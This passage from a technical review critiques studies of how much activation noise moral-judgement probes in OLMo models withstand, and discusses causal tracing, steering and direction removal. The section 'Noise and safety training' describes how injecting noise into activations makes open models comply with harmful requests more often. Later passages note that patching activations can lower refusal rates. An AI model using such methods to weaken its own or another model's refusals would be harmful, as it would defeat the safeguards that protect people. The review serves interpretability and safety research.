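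Where the measurement was taken probably explains some of it. OLMo-2 rescales the output of each feedforward step before adding it to the residual stream, but the output was measured before this rescaling. The last layer's figure of 8.78 is implausibly large for the amount actually added, because Reblitz-Richardson elsewhere reports an RMS of at most 1.66 for the whole stream at that layer. An addition of 8.78 could leave the stream that small only if it cancelled most of what was already there.

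Reblitz-Richardson had the same problem with OLMo-3 7B, which uses the same kind of rescaling. Adding up each component's contribution along one direction gave 3.05 times the true total. Including the rescaling brought the sum to within 0.01% of the true total. The factor of 74 should therefore not be read as the ratio between what the two models add to their streams, and measuring after the rescaling could give a very different number.

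The size of the feedforward output also has no simple relation to σ*. The main test adds noise to the whole residual stream, so σ* depends on the margin in that stream. If the dense model's margins were 74 times as wide, its σ* would be 74 times as high, but the measured σ* is only about four times as high. A more direct explanation for the difference is that the stream as a whole has smaller activations in OLMoE.

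Normalising by RMS tests this explanation, and Reblitz-Richardson did so with separate probes for the six moral categories.

| Average over six categories | OLMo-2 1B | OLMoE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw σ* | 5.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| RMS-normalised σ* | 10.0 | 8.2 | 1.2 |

Most of the measured gap disappears, leaving a factor of 1.2. That factor may understate the difference between the models, because the dense model had the grid's highest value for every category at every layer. OLMoE's average of 8.2 is consistent with about a quarter of its values being 3 and the rest 10. Some of its layers are therefore more fragile than the dense model's even relative to their scale, but this grid cannot measure by how much.

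Reblitz-Richardson also concludes that the fragility comes from the architecture and that no amount of training can remove it. The checkpoint results do not support this, because they cover accuracy and the differences between experts but not σ*. OLMoE and OLMo-2 also differ in their training data, settings and duration, any of which could affect the size of their activations. A fair test would need two models that differ only in whether they use experts.

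Reblitz-Richardson expects models that use a smaller share of their experts to be more fragile, and names Mixtral. But Mixtral uses two of its eight experts, a larger share than OLMoE's eight of 64. If dilution through averaging is the cause, the number of experts averaged should matter more than the share, and Mixtral should lose less signal than OLMoE because it averages two outputs rather than eight.

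### A larger model

The larger of two dense models had the higher critical noise. Reblitz-Richardson trained the six category probes on OLMo-2 7B, which has 7.3 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per layer. The average σ* was 10.6, compared with 5.0 for OLMo-2 1B. Reblitz-Richardson calls the difference a clean effect of model size.

The two numbers come from different noise grids. According to the paper, the standard grid stops at 10, but the grid for the 7B model went up to 100. The smaller model was tested on the standard grid, so it could not have averaged 10.6.

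The grid probably explains only part of the difference between the models, but in an extreme case it could explain all of it. Suppose every value for the 1B model were either 3 or 10. An average of 5.0 would then mean that 29% of them were at 10. If all of those layers would really have failed only at 30, the average would be 10.7, and the difference between the models would disappear. Recording every value above 10 in the larger model as 10 would make the grids match without any new experiment.

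An older pair of results does use the same upper limit for both models. With the pooled probe, which covers all six categories, OLMo-3 7B levelled off at about 5.3 on the original grid, and the finished OLMo-2 1B averaged 3.81. The larger model's figure is still higher, but by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.1. The comparison is imperfect because the models belong to different generations and their averages use different numbers of noise draws.

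Reblitz-Richardson did not match the activation scale in either comparison. Normalising by RMS would correct for the 7B model's larger activations but not for its greater width. The difference in width alone could raise σ* by a factor of √2, from the smaller model's 5.0 to about 7.1. These figures therefore do not establish that larger models separate moral from neutral sentences more securely, though they may well do so.

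### Moral categories

Reblitz-Richardson found no reliable difference between moral categories in how much noise OLMo-2 1B's distinctions withstood, and none appeared in the tests on OLMoE and OLMo-2 7B. If a model's distinction between caring and neutral acts did withstand much more noise than its distinction between loyal and neutral ones, developers might look more closely at how it handles loyalty.

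The order of the categories changes from model to model. In OLMo-2 1B, sanctity/degradation had a higher average σ* than care/harm, but in OLMoE it had a lower one, 2.33 compared with 3.76. In OLMo-2 7B, the averages ranged from 6.9 for fairness/cheating to 14.7 for loyalty/betrayal. The intervals overlap in all three models.

Moral Foundations Theory divides the six categories into those that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) and those that hold groups together (loyalty, authority and sanctity). The second set had a higher average σ* than the first in OLMo-2 1B (by 0.58) and OLMo-2 7B (by 4.2), and a lower one in OLMoE (by 0.41). The test could not have found any of these differences statistically significant, because there are only ten ways to divide six categories into two sets of three. Even if the theory's division gave the largest difference of all ten, the p-value would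 be 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05.

These results don't show that the categories are equally robust. With one draw of noise at one layer, detecting even a twofold difference in σ* would take about 200 test sentences per category, and each category had only 16. Averaging over draws and layers helps but cannot make up for having so few sentences.

### Dilemmas

Stated verdicts flip most often in ambiguous cases, so dilemmas might also be fragile inside the model. Reblitz-Richardson had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 300 short dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 possible pairs of categories. In one, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more pain. Each dilemma has a neutral counterpart.

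| Probe, on OLMo-2 1B | Raw σ* | RMS-normalised σ* |
|---|---|---|
| One category of simple statements | 5.02 | 10.0 |
| All dilemmas together | 3.81 | 10.0 |
| One type of dilemma | 3.55 | 9.31 |

More complex moral content appears more fragile in the raw values, but normalisation removes nearly all of this pattern. The dilemmas produce smaller activations than the simple statements, perhaps because averaging over the tokens of a longer text cancels out more of their differences.

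The grid's limit of 10 may still hide a difference. The slightly lower value for single types of dilemma is hard to interpret because each of those probes had about 16 training pairs and four test pairs. With so few test pairs, one wrong answer changes a probe's accuracy by 12.5 percentage points.

Using one probe for both kinds of text would not have avoided these problems. When Reblitz-Richardson applied probes trained on simple statements to the dilemmas, accuracy was only 61.3% in OLMo-2 1B and 54.0% in the 7B model. The direction the probes had learned still placed the moral text above its neutral partner in more than 90% of pairs, so the accuracy was low because the cut-off was wrong for the new kind of text. Because clean accuracy was already close to the 60% threshold or below it, σ* would have given almost no information about the dilemmas.

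Even a real difference would have had limited meaning, because the dilemma probes separate dilemmas from neutral text and do not indicate which side the model favours. A probe could still identify the nurse's story as a dilemma under very strong noise, even if a small change in wording changed the model's verdict.

### Pairs that contrast good and bad acts

The probe for the 200 compositional pairs comes closer to measuring a moral verdict, because it separates good acts from bad ones rather than moral content from neutral content.

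Reblitz-Richardson has since repeated the noise test on these pairs with the noise scaled to the RMS. The decline during training disappeared, as it had for the standard pairs. After accuracy levelled off, the raw average fell from 6.6 to 1.8, while the normalised average rose from 4.1 to 5.9. This removes the main evidence for the earlier suggestion that the model's ability to make these harder distinctions becomes more brittle with training.

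The two kinds of pairs still differed at the end of the same series of checkpoints, where the normalised average was 15.0 for the standard pairs, about 2.5 times as high as for the compositional ones. Part of this difference comes from the compositional probe's lower clean accuracy, which could account for a factor of about 1.7. The remaining factor of 1.5 could arise because the model separates good from bad acts by a narrower margin than moral from neutral ones, or because the compositional probe was trained on fewer pairs (160 instead of 192). Training both probes on equal numbers of pairs and publishing their margins would help distinguish these explanations.

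## Adding noise while the model runs

So far, the noise has only reached saved copies of the activations, so it could not change the model's answer. To find out whether noise changes what a model says, a researcher has to add it during the forward pass, the run through the layers in which the model turns a text into a prediction. If noise ε enters after layer 4, then layer 5 receives h₄ + ε, and the numbers that leave it are

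h₅ = h₄ + ε + F₅(h₄ + ε)

The error now consists of the noise itself, which the running sum carries forward, and the change the noise causes in layer 5's own computation. Layer 6 receives both. Later layers may shrink or enlarge the error, so no simple formula predicts when the answer will change, although one does for a linear probe. The researcher has to repeat the run with many draws of noise and check the output each time.

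### What earlier methods measured

Some of this work began with analogue chips, which can save energy but make slightly noisy calculations. Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022), in *Walking Noise*, tested which layers of a network tolerate such errors by adding noise to one layer at a time in small image and speech classifiers. They recorded the midpoint noise level, at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its best value to chance.

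The midpoint would also suit moral probes. If every sentence lies at the same distance m from a probe's boundary, some on the wrong side, the probe reaches its midpoint at σ = 1.48m, whatever its clean accuracy (this calculation is not in the paper). With the fixed threshold of 60%, however, a probe with lower clean accuracy fails at weaker noise even when the distances are the same.

Borras and colleagues also found that networks can resist noise by learning larger weights, which produce larger activations and so reduce the effect of the same noise. When they added noise during training, some networks' weights averaged 13 to 51 times the size of those in networks whose weights they had capped, depending on the layer. Differences in activation scale likewise made the comparison of layers in OLMo-2 1B misleading.

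Causal tracing, the method that Meng and colleagues used on facts such as the location of the Space Needle, compares a clean run with a corrupted one, which has noise on the subject's tokens, and a restored one, which also gets back its clean activations at one layer and one token. If P is the probability of the correct completion, then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

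Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. This drop is the total effect, which measures how much the answer depends on the subject's name. Restoring a single layer's activations at the subject's last token recovered the most at layer 15 of 48, an average of 8.7 percentage points. This recovery is the indirect effect, which measures how much of the lost information one set of activations can supply. However, a strong indirect effect is not a guide to where to edit the model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between the results of causal tracing and knowledge editing.

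Ren and colleagues add noise after every layer and measure escape noise, the smallest noise level σ at which the original prediction comes up in no more than half of the runs. The output usually still depends on the input at this level, although Reblitz-Richardson describes escape noise as the level at which it no longer does. When Ren and colleagues trained image classifiers with a growing share of random labels, which a network can only memorise, the average escape noise fell steadily.

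Under very strong noise, a network's predictions stop depending on its input. Ren and colleagues show that a noisy activation can be written as σv + r, where v depends on the noise and the network's weights but not on the input, and r stays within a fixed limit. As the noise strength σ grows, the first term outweighs the second, and the predictions reflect only the network's default answers. Their proof covers simpler networks than language models, but the same effect could distort any moral test with two answers. If strong noise made a model answer "yes" to everything, verdicts that started as "yes" would look perfectly robust and those that started as "no" would look fragile, even though the model no longer distinguished between the cases.

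### Designing a moral version

A test of moral judgement could combine these methods:

1. Write moral questions with two possible answers, and make "yes" the expected answer to half of them. Write control questions in the same format that have nothing to do with morality.
2. Run every question without noise and record D = log P(expected answer) − log P(other answer). A positive D means that the model prefers the expected answer.
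3. Add noise during the forward pass, with at least ten draws per question, and record how far D falls and how often the preferred answer changes.
4. Subtract the effect on the control questions from the effect on the moral ones.
5. Repeat this at other layers and noise levels. Pick the most sensitive layer using half of the questions, and report its effect on the other half.

The split in the last step keeps a chance result from being mistaken for a real difference between layers. With 32 layers, one will have the largest measured effect even if all are equally important. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses such a split to study factual recall, choosing layers on one set of cases and testing them on another.

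Adding noise at a single layer allows a comparison between layers, while adding it at every layer tests the model as a whole. The same σ produces different amounts of total noise in the two designs. If each of 16 layers receives independent noise with standard deviation σ and the later layers pass it on unchanged, the noise in the final activations has a standard deviation of σ√16, or 4σ, compared with σ when noise is added at one layer.

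The choice of tokens matters because information moves between them. Meng and colleagues propose that GPT-2 XL recalls a fact while it processes the subject's name, and that later layers copy the result to the end of the prompt. If a moral judgement works similarly, noise on the word "betrayed" would do much more damage in an early layer than in a late one, after the model has copied the information elsewhere. Noise on all the tokens would still reach the copied information, but it would also damage the question and the instructions. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) disturbs only the tokens of a chosen sentence, at every layer. If a model can recognise the noise, as that title indicates, its answer may partly be a response to the noise itself.

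The size of the noise also has to be chosen. Meng and colleagues set its standard deviation, σ, to three times that of the model's embeddings. When they used one times instead, the probability of the correct answer hardly fell, leaving too small an effect to trace. For noise inside the network, the equivalent would be a fixed multiple of the RMS of each layer's activations.

The control questions help distinguish a loss of moral judgement from a general breakdown in the model. For "She betrayed the woman", the moral question could be whether she did something wrong, and the control whether the sentence is in the past tense. If noise reduces D by 60% for the moral question and by 55% for the control, only the difference of five percentage points could be specific to morality. The two questions should have similar D without noise, because a weak preference reverses more easily than a strong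 one.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses stricter controls in a test that replaces the activity of selected neurons with its average instead of adding noise. The test measures the effect on moral, normative and descriptive pairs, then subtracts the average effect of replacing ten random sets of neurons with similar activity. An effect counts as specifically moral only if the loss is greater on the moral pairs than on the normative ones. A noise test could use the same comparison to check whether an effect is specific to moral judgements or applies to any judgement about what people should do.

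### Causal tracing of moral judgements in OLMo-3 7B

Reblitz-Richardson used a moral version of causal tracing on OLMo-3 7B, which has 32 layers, numbered from 0. The *DeepSteer* tool for this measures how much noise at each layer lowers the score of the expected answer, without restoring any clean activations. This drop, labelled an indirect effect in the documentation, is closer to what Meng and colleagues call the total effect, except that the noise is added inside the network instead of to the embeddings.

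| Checkpoint | Layer where noise had the largest effect | Layer where the probe was most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 0 |
| Second | 5 | 19 |
| Last | 0 | 10 |

At the last checkpoint, the model seems to depend most on layer 0, while the moral distinction is easiest to read at layer 10. Reblitz-Richardson calls this an uncontrolled, exploratory observation for two reasons. The layer where the probes are most accurate changes with the random seed used to train them, so its position is unreliable. The tracing also has no specificity control, so noise at layer 0 might disrupt an answer about grammar or geography just as much.

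Activations grow with depth, so noise of a fixed size is strongest relative to the activations in early layers. An early peak would therefore be likely even if the questions had nothing to do with morality, though the paper does not draw this inference. The table shows the relative strength of noise with σ = 3, using activation sizes from OLMo-2 1B because Reblitz-Richardson did not report them for OLMo-3 7B.

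| Layer | RMS | Noise relative to activations |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.13 | 23 times as large |
| Late | 1.0 | 3 times as large |
| Last | 1.66 | 1.8 times as large |

The paper does not state the noise level, so we don't know whether the tracing used σ = 3. That value comes from an example in the documentation of *DeepSteer*, which also limits the test to 40 prompts. It resembles the rule of three standard deviations, but the units appear to differ. Meng and colleagues multiplied the spread of the embeddings by three, and used a σ of 0.025 for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The 3.0 in the example seems to be an absolute value, which would be 120 times as large.

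A second reason to expect an early peak is that earlier noise affects more layers. Noise at layer 0 corrupts the input of all 31 later layers, and this number falls to zero at the last layer. Scaling the noise to each layer's RMS would remove the first cause of an early peak but not this one. Control questions would account for both, because they would show how much early noise damages any answer. All three observed peaks lie within the first six layers, as expected from either cause.

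Even two reliable peaks would not show that the model stores moral information in one place and uses it in another. Everything that reaches layer 10 has passed through layer 0, so severe damage at layer 0 could destroy the same information that a probe reads at layer 10. The paper doesn't give the unit of the measured effect, so readers cannot tell whether the effect at layer 0 was much larger than at neighbouring layers or only slightly larger.

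### Noise and safety training

Noise can also weaken the effects of safety training. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added random noise to the activations of several open models while the models responded to harmful requests. Most of the models gave harmful answers significantly more often. Larger models were not consistently more resistant, and neither of the two main kinds of safety training in the study gave clearly better protection.

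A second model graded the answers and may have counted some incoherent text as harmful. Shahani and Scheutz reduced this risk by checking answers themselves and avoiding noise that made the text unreadable. Unlike the other models, Qwen2.5 went from refusing to producing nothing or nonsense as the noise increased, with no harmful stage in between. Shahani and Scheutz suggest that its reinforcement learning, which rewarded harmless answers, made its refusals more deeply built in. But Qwen2.5 also differed from its predecessor in design and in the amount of training text, so the study cannot identify the cause.

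More fine-tuning did not reliably improve robustness to noise. Shahani and Scheutz trained copies of one small model on maths problems, varying the number of different problems and how often each copy saw them. More training improved the results at first, but under strong noise all the copies performed about equally. They infer that deeper safety training would be no more robust, but they did not test this. A maths answer can fail because of one wrong step in a long calculation, whereas a model can settle on a refusal in its first few words, so noise may affect the two differently.

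These results fit the idea that noise easily disrupts shallow alignment. They don't establish it, because the study did not compare refusals learned in fine-tuning with similar behaviour learned in pre-training, which noise might also disrupt. A refusal is also different from a moral judgement, since a model could comply with a harmful request and still say, if asked, that the request was wrong. Testing both in the same model under the same noise would show whether the refusals fail before the judgements do.

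Shahani and Scheutz also report that noise caused more arithmetic errors but left the overall structure of a model's mathematical reasoning largely intact. They suggest that safety training based on reasoning might therefore be more robust. The evidence for this is thin, because the test had 15 competition questions and the model solved only four of them without noise.

### The missing test of stated verdicts

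A brief search found no study that adds noise to a model's activations and measures how its stated moral verdicts change. The causal tracing of OLMo-3 7B comes close, but it scores an expected completion in a base model, not a stated verdict.

Other studies change activations in a more targeted way. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the Knobe effect, the tendency to call a side effect intentional more readily when it is harmful than when it is helpful. To find where the bias arises, they patched three open models layer by layer, replacing activations with those from another run. Patching can test a specific explanation, but it does not measure how much random disturbance a judgement can withstand.

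The Reddit stories from van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study would suit the missing test well. Two of the four models that judged them, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek V3, have public weights, and the verdicts under eleven kinds of rewriting already exist. A researcher could add noise scaled to each layer's RMS, ask for the same five verdicts, and use factual questions about each story as the control. If the stories whose verdicts flip under rewording also flip under weaker noise than the others, the two tests probably detect the same uncertainty. If different stories flip, a model's resistance to rewording would be a poor guide to its resistance to noise.

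## Checking what the probe reads and whether the model uses it

A high critical noise shows that a wide margin separates two kinds of sentence in a layer's activations. It doesn't show what the probe responds to or whether the model's answers depend on that. A probe could withstand strong noise even if it only recognises words such as "betrayed", or if it reads moral information the model never uses. In either case, the result would reveal little about how stable a moral judgement is.

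### How far vocabulary goes

To measure the lexical floor, Reblitz-Richardson trained a classifier on word counts alone, keeping both sentences of each pair together in either the training or the test data. The classifier sorted 86% of the standard sentences correctly. The probes on OLMo-2 1B reach about 95%, so the model's activations add about nine percentage points.

The floor also matches the order in which distinctions become readable during training.

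| Distinction | Lexical floor | First step with 70% probe accuracy | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral or neutral | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Positive or negative adjective | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Good or bad act in context | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

Probes detect a distinction earlier the easier it is to make from single words. The early rise in moral probe accuracy may therefore show only that the model has learned which words are morally loaded. Reblitz-Richardson accepts this and relies on a different test to support the claim that the model represents more than vocabulary.

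### Pairs that keep the act the same

The test uses the 200 compositional pairs, in which the action stays the same and a word or two elsewhere makes it good or bad. They come in four constructions of 50 pairs each:

- **Motive:** she lied to her parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" her younger brother.
- **Target:** he gave the last loaf of bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger.
- **Consequence:** he kept a secret to keep his sister "safe" or "hurt".
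- **Role:** a judge accepted a gift to free an "innocent" or a "guilty" prisoner.

The sentences contain none of 47 strongly loaded words, such as "murder". The word-count classifier still labels 63% of them correctly, so the remaining vocabulary carries some information about the label.

Reblitz-Richardson then trained a probe on three of the constructions and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of their swapped words. In the finished OLMo-2 1B, the probe averaged 84.8% on the held-out construction, close to its 85.8% when no construction was held out. The word-count classifier scored only 59.8%. The probe's score on this test rose from 55% before the model was trained to about 82% by step 9,000 of training, then stayed level.

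Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model reads moral value from context. The result rules out a probe that has only memorised the training words, but the word-count classifier is a weak baseline because it treats every word as unrelated to every other. Learning that "humiliate" marks a bad act doesn't help it classify "hurt". A language model's embeddings already place related words near each other, so a probe could learn a general direction for unkind words and apply it to new ones without using the rest of the sentence.

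The pleasantness of individual words cannot explain the whole result. "Hungry" is an unpleasant word and "wealthy" a pleasant one, yet giving bread to a hungry stranger is better than giving it to a wealthy one. The probe still scored at least 80% on every held-out construction. But the embeddings may already link "hungry" to charity. Running the same transfer test on the average of each sentence's embeddings, before any layer has processed them, would show how much the layers add.

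A stricter test would use the same words in a different order, as in "She lied to protect him, not to humiliate him" and "She lied to humiliate him, not to protect him". These two sentences have the same average embedding, so a probe could beat chance only if the layers had combined the words. Even the "role" pairs are not this strict, since the published examples still swap one word for another.

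Reblitz-Richardson also describes a test on paraphrases of the sentences but did not run it. It would be useful to compare the results with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's finding that retelling a story often flips a model's stated verdict. If the probed judgement stayed the same when the story was retold, the instability would probably arise after the point where the probe reads the activations.

### Moral content, judgement in general, or the word "morally"

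A probe can pass these tests and still respond to something broader than morality. Rude, careless and ugly things are also bad in some way, and a model might process them the same way it processes immoral things. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* tests this in 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, half of them base models and half assistants.

The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases and had five people rate them. They kept 80 moral pairs, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and 107 pairs that involve other norms, such as inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip. Another 40 pairs described things without judging anyone's conduct. The models completed each phrase twice, once with "is morally" added and once with only "is". The researchers measured how strongly the models favoured positive words such as "justified"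 over negative ones such as "wrong".

They focused on attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. For each pair, they ran the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with its output for the better phrase, and recorded the change in the preference. If e is the effect of one head on a pair, then

share of a head = |e| / (sum of |e| over all heads)

An earlier search had identified ten heads in each model that seemed specific to morality. Tests on the new pairs showed that the models use these heads for evaluation in general. The heads carried a similar share of the effect for moral pairs and for pairs about other norms. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Replacing the ten heads' output with its average removed a median of 23% of the preference on moral pairs and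 28% on the others.

A comparison with neutral text would have missed this. When the researchers compared moral pairs with descriptive ones without converting the effects into shares, 442 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B looked significantly more important for moral content. The standard moral probe has the same weakness, because it only contrasts moral sentences with neutral ones. Testing it on sentences about bad manners and careless mistakes would show whether it also classifies those as moral.

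The word "morally" caused a separate error. Features are directions that a separately trained network extracts from a model's activations. One set of features in Llama-3.2-1B had an average strength of 0.150 on moral prompts ending in "morally", but 0.007 when "typically" replaced that word. Adding "morally" to neutral prompts raised their average strength from 0.001 to 0.096. The features were therefore responding mostly to the cue word, not to moral content. The 240 standard pairs avoid this problem because they contain no question, but a probe trained at the end of "Was this morally wrong?" may be reading the question.

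The models still distinguish morality from other norms. Given five example sentences and the prompt "is a matter of", they favoured the same standard as the human raters for 81% to 92% of the prompts. In seven of the eight models tested, removing or swapping a direction linked to moral words weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2% to 11%, and on other pairs by less or not at all. Specifically moral information therefore contributes slightly to the verdict.

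### The shared moral direction

Reblitz-Richardson's work on the geometry of moral directions raises a similar question about emotion. A probe's weights define a direction in the activations, and the cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each of the six moral categories in OLMo-2 1B and found an average cosine of 0.26 between the probes' directions.

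Six directions with equal cosines of 0.26 would each have 38% of their squared length along one shared direction:

(1 + 5 × 0.26) / 6 = 0.38

For six unrelated directions, the figure would be only 17%. The categories are therefore distinct but share something that a probe trained on all six together can use.

For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on six non-moral distinctions: sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The average cosine between these probes was 0.013, although every probe was perfectly accurate at its best layer. But when six non-moral sets were all contrasted with the same 40 neutral sentences, the cosine rose to 0.53. Much of that overlap came from the shared neutral sentences. The moral probes avoid this because each moral sentence has its own neutral partner.

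The moral categories may overlap because they are all emotionally charged. Betrayal, cruelty and rescue stir more emotion than a quarterly report, and only one of the six non-moral distinctions, sentiment, involves emotion. A set that mixes sentiment with tense and grammar would show little overlap even if emotion had a very strong direction of its own. Reblitz-Richardson identifies the missing control, a set of emotionally charged but non-moral sentences with matched neutral partners, but has not run it. The charged sentences would need to cover happy and unhappy events, such as winning a prize or losing a house in a flood, because the moral sentences include both good and bad deeds. Without this control, we can't rule out that the critical noise of the standard probe partly measures how well the model's representation of emotion withstands noise.

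The directions also depend heavily on the sentences used to find them. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed them for OLMo-2 7B from 30 published moral scenarios, and the new directions for the six categories had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the originals. All six cosines are positive, which is some evidence of a common signal, and each new direction comes from only five scenarios. But even at a cosine of 0.21, the projection of one direction onto the other keeps only 4% of its squared length, so altering one in an experiment may barely affect the other.

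A dilemma's direction overlaps only slightly with the directions of the two categories in conflict. Typically, about 12% of its squared length lies in the plane those two directions span, compared with 4% for unrelated categories. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the rest represents the conflict itself, but also finds that the dilemmas' different writing style explains part of it.

### Information that a base model holds but does not use

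Even a probe that reads the intended information shows only that the information is present. *Decoded but Unused* (2026), an anonymous paper under review for a workshop, compares the base and assistant versions of Gemma-3-4B. The researchers took 100 dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, wrote sympathetic, condemning and abstract versions of each, and then made four measurements.

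The researchers used a linear probe to test whether the activations distinguished the sympathetic version from the condemning one. They used cosine similarity to check whether this difference pointed towards the answer "Yes" rather than "No". They then used patching, which copies activations from one run into another, to test whether the difference affected the answer. They also replaced the output of selected attention heads with its average.

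| | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy at the best layer | 92% | 97% |
| Shift towards "Yes" in the sympathetic version | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| Dilemmas that shifted towards "Yes" | 51% | 83% |
| Cosine with the "Yes" direction at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The shift is measured in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. A shift of 12.18 multiplies the odds of "Yes" against "No" by about 195,000. The base model's answer hardly moved, although its probe was nearly as accurate as the assistant's.

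Patching and head replacement confirmed that the assistant uses the information. Copying the last token's activations at layer 20 from the condemning version into the sympathetic one reproduced 89% of the difference between the answers. Copying in the other direction reproduced 52%. Replacing the output of ten attention heads reduced the shift by 59%, while replacing ten random heads had almost no effect. Nine other assistants, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, also favoured the sympathetic versions.

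The paper concludes that training the assistant changed how the model reads out a representation it already had. For this pair of models, there is good evidence that the answer came to depend on the framing. The claim that the base model does not use it is less certain, because a base model may not treat the prompt as a question to answer with "Yes" or "No". The seven base models in the 14-model study preferred "justified" to "wrong" for better conduct when the task was only to complete a sentence. A fair test of Gemma's base model would also use sentence completion.

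The probe may also be relying partly on word choice, since it scored at least 85% at every layer in both models, and sympathetic and condemning accounts naturally use different words. But emotional vocabulary doesn't fully explain the assistant's shift, because its answers still moved by 10.78 logits on ten dilemmas with matched length, style and emotional vocabulary. Pleasant and unpleasant descriptions of food, music, places and weather produced a cosine of only 0.02 at layer 25. This is some evidence that emotional charge isn't the explanation here, but it concerns how a story is framed, not the shared direction in OLMo.

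The comparison matters for the noise tests because nearly all of them used base models. A moral distinction with a wide margin in a base model may have no effect on its answers, and later training could make the answers depend on that distinction without widening the margin.

### Removing a direction

A direct way to test whether a model uses a direction is to remove it while the model runs. If w stands for the probe's weights and h for the activations, the new activations are

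h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

The probe then gives the same output for every sentence. If the model relied on this direction alone, its moral answers should change.

In *Output Dilution*, Reblitz-Richardson mentions that suppressing probe directions in dense models of about 1 billion parameters did not capture the models' behaviour, and attributes this to redundancy. A negative result like this could mean either that the model does not use the information or that it gets the same information from other directions that the experiment did not suppress.

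A calculation from the OLMo-2 1B results makes the second explanation plausible. The direction given by a probe's weights had a cosine of about 0.7 with the difference between the average moral and average neutral activations. Removing that direction would therefore leave √(1 − 0.7²), or about 71%, of the difference. A newly trained probe would probably succeed again, and the model could also use what remains. To interpret a negative result, a researcher needs to keep removing directions and retraining the probe until it does no better than chance.

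Experiments on the assistant version of OLMo-3 7B also suggest that one direction is too few. Reblitz-Richardson used 42 matched pairs of requests that differed in harmful content, and copied activations from one request to the other along a limited number of moral directions. The table shows the effect as a share of the effect of copying all the activations.

| Directions copied | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
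|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

In the original 23 pairs, copying along random directions had almost no effect. The model's moral judgement thus depends on information spread over several directions, and its refusals depend on less of that information. Copying along the single direction with the most variance also had almost no effect, so a direction can be prominent in the activations without affecting the outcome.

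### Adding a direction

Steering experiments add a direction instead of removing one, and their results are more positive. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied base and assistant models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for scenarios about one moral category, such as care, and subtracted the average for other categories or for breaches of social convention. During a run, they added a multiple of this direction v to the last token's activations:

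h′ = h + αv

The models' answers shifted predictably in the relevant moral category. Yu and colleagues got similar shifts from small sets of features that matched the direction. They conclude that these internal representations have a causal role in the models' moral output.

The result is consistent with the failed suppression. Adding a direction shows that the later layers can respond to it, while removing it tests whether the model needs it. A model with several copies of the same information could respond when any one copy is strengthened and still work when any one is removed. Steering alone therefore does not show that a model ordinarily relies on the direction.

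It also does not show that the direction is specifically moral. In the 14-model study, the researchers computed a direction from norms such as etiquette and prudence alone. Adding this direction made every model judge both moral and descriptive phrases more favourably.

Steering experiments also need a comparison with random directions of the same length, because strong steering can change an answer just by disrupting the model. Earlier work reported that steering Llama-3.1-8B along a "harmfulness" direction reversed 23% of its replies. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test with stronger controls, that direction reversed none of 100 replies, while the most disruptive of 20 random directions reversed 61% at half strength and 83% at full strength. Reblitz-Richardson also removed and steered moral directions in OLMo-2 7B, but without comparing them with random directions, so those results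 are only preliminary evidence that the model uses the moral directions.

### The token where an assistant decides

Researchers often examine activations at the token that marks the end of the user's turn, because the assistant's reply starts right after it and the model's decision should be visible there. At this token, even known moral directions failed Reblitz-Richardson's test of overlap with a model's moral directions.

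The problem is that the activations at this token vary in few ways. By the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions share the variance, the four assistants tested had about 9 to 15 effective dimensions there. Across the words of the request, three of them had 33 to 40. In a space with D effective dimensions, a random direction typically scores

√(r / D)

against a set of r moral directions. With three moral directions and the 14.7 dimensions of OLMo-3 7B, that is 0.45. With 40 dimensions, it would be 0.27.

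The known moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, which was no better than a typical random direction and below the test's cut-off. A low score on this test is therefore not evidence that the model's decisions don't depend on moral information.

A probe trained at the decision token to distinguish refusing from complying can still work, since it does not depend on overlap with a moral space. A low number of dimensions is only a warning sign. GPT-OSS-20B had about as few as the others, but its known moral directions scored 0.53, above a cut-off of 0.48. Measuring the known directions is therefore a better check than counting dimensions.

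The choice of layer can hide an effect too. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying in activations from a harmless request at layers 8, 12 and 14 made refusal less likely, but doing so at layer 16 had no clear effect. Reblitz-Richardson infers that whether to refuse was already settled by then. Tests on requests that a model almost always refuses can also hide an effect, because adding more harmful content cannot raise the refusal rate much further.

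### Controls to run, in order

The early controls need no more than text and saved activations, and failing one of them can make the later, more expensive ones unnecessary.

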